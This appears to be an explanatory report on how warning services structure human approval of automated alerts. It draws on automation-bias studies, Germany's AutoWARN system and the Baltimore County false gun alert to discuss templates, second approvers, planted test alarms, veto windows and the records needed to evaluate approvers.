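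Warning researchers generally want an alert to cover five things: who sent it, what the hazard is, where it is, when it will arrive and what to do. A free-text alert in English and 14 other languages would contain 75 such statements, 70 of them in languages the approver might not read. With a template, translators check the fixed wording once, in advance. The approver then checks that the template is the right one and that the place and time are correct, and the software inserts the same values into every language version.

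Wireless carriers will have to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages from 2028. State and local authorities could gain the most. GAO found that they sent most of their phone alerts in English only between December 2019 and December 2024. Those alerts can include evacuation orders, which Weather Service messages don't.

A template doesn't help if someone picks the wrong one, as the officer in Hawaii did. A mistake in the fixed wording will also recur in every alert that uses the template until somebody notices. And some emergencies require information that nobody wrote into a template beforehand, such as which of two bridges is still open.

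Agencies can combine the two methods. The Weather Service's translation software already reuses reviewed sentences and generates only the new ones, so a display could highlight the new ones for an approver who has only a minute to review the alert. An agency could also have a language model draft its templates months ahead, when meteorologists and native speakers have time to debate them. This approach would have suited the Missoula map well, because the locations of Idaho's towns don't change between forecasts and the office needed to check a base map only once.

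## What makes an approval step a real check?

An agency that prepares templates in advance can do much of the checking at a quieter time, but somebody may still have to decide within minutes whether to send a particular alert. The agency can try to make that person more careful through accountability, a second approver, training or test cases. It can also redesign the step so that fewer alerts have to wait for a person. Most of the evidence on making people more careful comes from simulators, so nobody knows how large the effects would be in a warning centre.

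### Answering for the result

Approvers can be held accountable without delaying a warning if their decisions are reviewed afterwards. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task with a fallible computer aid and told most of them that they would have to justify some part of their performance. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those who expected to justify their speed or how well they tracked a target showed no reduction in these errors.

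An agency that reviews only how quickly its alerts go out may get faster alerts without better checking, while reviewing only false alerts gives approvers a reason to reject alerts they are unsure about.

When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in a simulator, it had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise linked the benefit to people's own sense of being accountable. However, careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, and Mosier and colleagues found the pattern among pilots only when they looked back through the results. Pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can't add much, and the same could be true of forecasters.

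Accountability may help most when the automated aid is less reliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

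Holding people accountable for accuracy seems to help more than making them explain their reasoning. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) state their finding in their title, *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people held accountable for their accuracy forecast better than people held accountable only for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The weekly rankings that seemed to improve rain forecasts in the western United States in the 1970s were also based on results.

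An agency would probably gain more from comparing each decision with what happened than from asking for a written justification. If it does ask for one, the approver should write it after the decision, for releases as well as rejections. Otherwise, people may release a doubtful alert to avoid the typing, much as Beck's participants did. All of this rests on few studies. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins notes that little research on accountability covers people working with automation.

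### A second approver

Adding a colleague did little to reduce automation bias in experiments. In another study from 2000, Skitka and colleagues compared students working alone with students in pairs. The pairs were just as likely to overlook events the automated aid hadn't announced and to follow its wrong recommendations. Mosier and colleagues found the same with professional aircrews a year later.

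Two people who look at the same display can easily make the same mistake, and each may count on the other to check. But a second approver may not help even if the two work independently. Suppose each passes 95 percent of true alarms and 40 percent of false ones, like the careful approver in the earlier examples, and either can stop an alert. Together they pass 16 percent of false alarms and about 90 percent of true ones. For the moderate hazard, checking then prevents a net 0.13 units of harm per alarm, the same as with one approver. If the second person starts only after the first has finished, and the delay doubles, the net benefit falls to 0.09.

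Preventing slips of the hand is a better reason for a two-person rule, because two people are unlikely to make the same slip. In Hawaii, almost any of the other warning officers would have stopped the missile alert, because they knew it was a drill. A second person can also prevent one employee from sending a false alert on purpose.

For these purposes, the colleague only needs to confirm that the message is live and not a test, names the right hazard, and covers the intended area, which takes a few seconds. Because they don't judge the hazard again, they are much less likely to reject a true alert. The agency also needs a rule for nights when only one person is on duty. For a flash flood, letting that person send the alert alone after a minute would be safer than leaving them to search for a supervisor, as the dispatcher in Kerr County had to.

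### Training people on the machine's mistakes

People check a machine's advice more thoroughly when they have seen it fail than when they have only been told that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to manage faults in a simulated life-support system with a computer that suggested diagnoses. Those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later opened more of the readings they needed to check the computer's advice than those who were only told it might be wrong.

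They still didn't check everything. The experiment was also too small to show whether the extra checking led to fewer wrong decisions, because most participants in each group didn't follow the later wrong diagnosis.

Teaching people about automation bias has had mixed results. In the experiment with student pairs, it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. With professional aircrews, neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation had any effect. These results are discouraging for the EU's approach in Article 14, which relies partly on making overseers aware of the bias.

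A warning service could instead replay its own system's failures. Seismologists could work through the five bad readings from Nevada, and flood forecasters could see what the model does when a gauge sticks. These exercises happen off shift, so they do not delay alerts. How long the benefit lasts is unclear, but if people relax after a long run of correct output, one session when they join is unlikely to be enough.

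### Planting false alarms

Airport screeners practise on the job with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. After the screener decides as usual, the software reveals that the threat was fake and records whether the screener caught it. Real bombs are so rare that supervisors could hardly measure detection any other way.

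The records can also show when performance slips. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of records from an Australian airport and found that threat detection declined after about ten minutes of screening, but only when bags were coming through quickly.

A warning service could do the same by mixing recorded false alarms with real ones. Planted cases might also keep approvers alert, because people find rare errors harder to spot, but the service would need many of them. If about one event in 95 is false, as with ShakeAlert, planting one false alarm per 95 events raises the share of errors to only about 2 percent, and reaching 10 percent would take about nine.

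To estimate *b*, the chance that an approver passes a false alarm, to within about 10 percentage points, a service would need to plant roughly 90 false alarms per person, or nearly two a week for a year. It would also have to include recordings of real hazards. Otherwise approvers would learn to reject unfamiliar cases as probable tests, which would be dangerous in a real storm.

Each planted case takes as long to check as a real one and could delay a real alert that arrives at the same time. The software can drop the test when that happens, but the service then learns less about how people perform when they are busy. The service must also prevent planted alarms from reaching the public, or it could repeat Hawaii's false missile alert.

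### Which alerts should wait for a person?

For earthquakes, automatic release is the only practical choice, and people do their checking before and after the event. Slower hazards allow other arrangements.

One option is to release each alert automatically unless somebody vetoes it within a set time, so the public is still warned if the approver is asleep or out of reach. This lets a few more false alerts through but loses far fewer true ones. Take the careful approver and the moderate hazard again, and suppose the approver fails to respond to one alarm in 20. If those alarms never go out, the approval step's net benefit shrinks to about 0.02 per alarm. If they go out when the veto period ends, and that period takes no longer than a normal check, the benefit is about 0.12.

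The length of the period has to suit the hazard, and the approver should be able to release a sound alert before it ends. The system should also record whether anyone opened the alert, because a lack of response could mean that the approver agreed or that nobody looked.

Another arrangement sends likely alarms straight out and holds only the doubtful ones. Suppose half of a machine's alarms are 90 percent likely to be true and the other half only 10 percent. With the same approver and hazard, the average benefit per alarm would be:

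| Policy | Average benefit per alarm |
|---|---|
| Release every alarm automatically | 2.00 |
| Approver checks every alarm | 2.13 |
| Release likely alarms and discard doubtful ones, with no approver | 2.20 |
| Release likely alarms, and the approver checks doubtful ones | 2.25 |

In this example, software that sorts its alarms well does better alone than an approver who checks every alarm. Having the approver check only the doubtful half of the software's alarms does slightly better still, with half as many checks.

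The ranking depends on the machine giving accurate probabilities. The false Nevada alert met ShakeAlert's criteria for publication, and Google's software indicated no uncertainty when it wrongly estimated that Türkiye's earthquake was moderate. A rule based on the machine's confidence could have missed both errors. Some alerts, such as evacuation orders, also need human approval no matter how likely the hazard is.

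### How Germany's weather service divides the work

The German weather service (Deutscher Wetterdienst, or DWD) automates the work before and after the forecaster's decision. *AutoWARN* (Reichert, 2009) describes software that combines observations, radar, statistical forecasts and weather models into continuously updated warning proposals. A forecaster controls the proposals and changes them if necessary.

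The forecaster creates a "warning status", a set of outlines on a map with details of each hazard. According to Rosert (2017), in *CAP at the Deutscher Wetterdienst*, forecasters using an older system had to issue and manage a separate warning for each area, such as each of 294 districts. Now they draw an outline once, and separate software works out which of about 11,000 municipalities it covers, resolves overlaps by fixed rules, writes the text and sends it to phones, fire departments and the media. This saves time on the parts that need little judgement, but because the rules are applied after the last human check, a mistake in them would reach the public.

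DWD has also tried to limit how much forecasters have to review. *The automated generation of weather warning proposals* (Schröder, Reichert and Heizenreder, 2015) argues that the software should show only proposals that differ significantly from warnings already in force. *Improving Decision Support Systems for the Operational Weather and Warning Services* (Reichert and Schröder, 2018) reports that AutoWARN now takes existing warnings and its own previous proposal into account, which reduces editing. A possible drawback is that if an existing warning is wrong and the software agrees with it, the forecaster sees nothing new that would prompt them to reconsider it.

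Switzerland's weather service is building a tool that proposes warnings to forecasters for its next warning system. *Generating automatic warning proposals for forecasters at MeteoSwiss* (Beusch and Mahlstein, 2025) describes an algorithm for heavy rain that merges nearby areas with the same warning level and removes small ones, using limits that forecasters set. A forecaster can judge a few large areas much faster than hundreds of small, scattered ones. But they can't restore a small area of dangerous rain that the algorithm removed unless they also look at the original data.

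Schröder and colleagues found that the German proposals would allow warnings of strong gusts and continuous rain to go out earlier with similar accuracy. Hirsch, Schröder and colleagues (2017), in *Improving automated weather warning proposals in AutoWARN*, say the proposals could even feed fully automated products.

Yet forecasters have kept the decision for longer than DWD's early plans suggested. Reichert wrote that DWD's strategy for 2006 to 2015 called for automating the entire warning process. In 2026, Hammelmann, Brune and colleagues still described a manual workflow for thunderstorms in *Closing the gap between nowcasting and warning*, with warnings following the detection of a storm. *Developing a new warning system at the German Meteorological Service* lists short lead times among the current system's drawbacks.

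DWD is now testing more automation on less sudden hazards. *Automated Warnings* (Felsberg, Königer and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that continuously generates warnings for gusts, frost and rain, using forecasts up to seven days ahead. These are sensible hazards to start with. A frost warning issued three days ahead gives people time to notice a correction, and a false one does little harm.

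### A cancelled alarm that still brought the police

Whoever finds that an alert is false should be able to cancel it at once, without anyone else's approval. Hawaii's agency could have corrected its missile alert more than half an hour earlier if it had had a correction ready to send. The authority to cancel alone should be narrower for a warning that was justified when it was issued. A scientist who cancels a tsunami warning because the first wave was small could send people back to the beach before a larger one arrives.

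A rejection also has to reach everyone who might act on the alarm. On 20 October 2025, it failed to do so at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, where software from a company called Omnilert searches camera images for guns. The software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of crisps after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) and the students' later lawsuit, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, give the sequence:

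- Shortly before 7:04 p.m., Omnilert's own staff looked at the image and forwarded the alert, according to the lawsuit.
- By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police sergeant had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.
- At 7:23, the first officer arrived. Police, many with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched four teenagers, and found no weapon.

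The district's reviewers caught an error that both the software and the company's staff had let through. In a later false alarm in Florida, the review itself seems to have failed. Analysts at a different company, ZeroEyes, are supposed to confirm each detection before it goes out, but a school still went into lockdown over a clarinet, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*.

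Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the Kenwood case, and The Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the picture. Zooming in like this on a phone could cause someone to miss the cancellation, which arrived as a separate text. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after she spoke to police who had already cleared the grounds.

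The school system's rule required safety staff to validate or cancel each alert, and others were to receive it only "for awareness purposes". But the principal had an alarming picture and a police officer to call, so she could act on the alert whether or not the rule allowed it. The inspector general also found the school system loses control of the notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

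The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training them twice a year. Investigators couldn't confirm the earlier training because the school system had no attendance logs. The recommendations are reasonable, but they still depend on people noticing a second message. It would be safer to change the alert itself, so that anyone who opened the link after 7:06 saw "cancelled" across the picture.

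The district could also send unreviewed alerts only to the reviewers. The principal would then learn of a real attack only after the review, which took about two minutes here, and that delay could matter a great deal. But fewer than 1 percent of the thousands of alerts the software had sent since 2023 required a call to the police.

Four students sued the school system, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. They claim that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the school system says she didn't know about it, and no court has decided which account is true. They also claim that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). Its software sent the cancellation to everyone who had received the alert, but this didn't keep the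 alert canceled.

Public warnings pass through even more intermediaries, including broadcasters, siren operators and the makers of phone apps. The Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format for warning messages, helps by including in each update a reference to the message it replaces. According to Rosert, DWD's system adds a code for areas that are no longer under a warning, and another to keep apps from notifying people again about something they already know. People are less likely to turn off notifications if they get fewer of them. But the correction to a false alert should sound on every phone that received the original, so an agency needs to test that apps treat it differently from a routine update.

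### What should a warning service record?

A service can learn whether its approvers work only if it keeps the alarms they reject and later finds out whether a hazard occurred. Suppose its records for one year look like this:

| | Approver released it | Approver rejected it | No alarm from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard occurred | 95 | 5 | 20 |
| No hazard | 40 | 60 | Not counted |

The approvers passed 95 of 100 true alarms (*a* = 0.95) and 40 of 100 false ones (*b* = 0.40). The public saw 135 alerts, about 70 percent of them true, and got no warning of 25 hazards. Nobody could tell from those results alone that the approvers had stopped 60 false alerts, or that they had rejected true alarms for five of the 25 hazards and the machine had missed the other 20.

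Even with 100 true alarms, the approvers' real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent. For a deadly hazard, where the rate falls in that range could determine whether the step does more good than harm. A service with few real hazards would need to pool several years of records or rely on planted cases. Baltimore County's reviewers would too, because so few of their alerts involve a real threat that missing most guns might not show up in the figures.

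Finding out what happened after a rejection takes deliberate effort. Staff may look harder for tornado damage where they issued a warning, and a flood on an uninhabited stretch of river may go unnoticed. If the service checks rejected alarms less thoroughly than released ones, it will miss some of the alarms that approvers wrongly rejected, and *a* will look too high.

The service should time each decision from when the machine raises the alarm, because a supervisor who decides in ten seconds may have taken half an hour to find. It should look at its slowest decisions as well as the typical one. If 19 alerts each wait one minute and the twentieth waits an hour, the median is one minute, but the twentieth accounts for most of the lost time. For cancelled alarms, the service should measure the time until the last person who could act on the alarm has seen the cancellation.

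It would also help to record what the software would have sent by itself, and when. The service could then compare those alerts with the ones people received for the same storms and rivers. But if it ranks approvers by any one of these numbers, they will have a reason to improve that number even if the others get worse. For example, an approver judged only on *b* could get a perfect score by rejecting every proposed alert.
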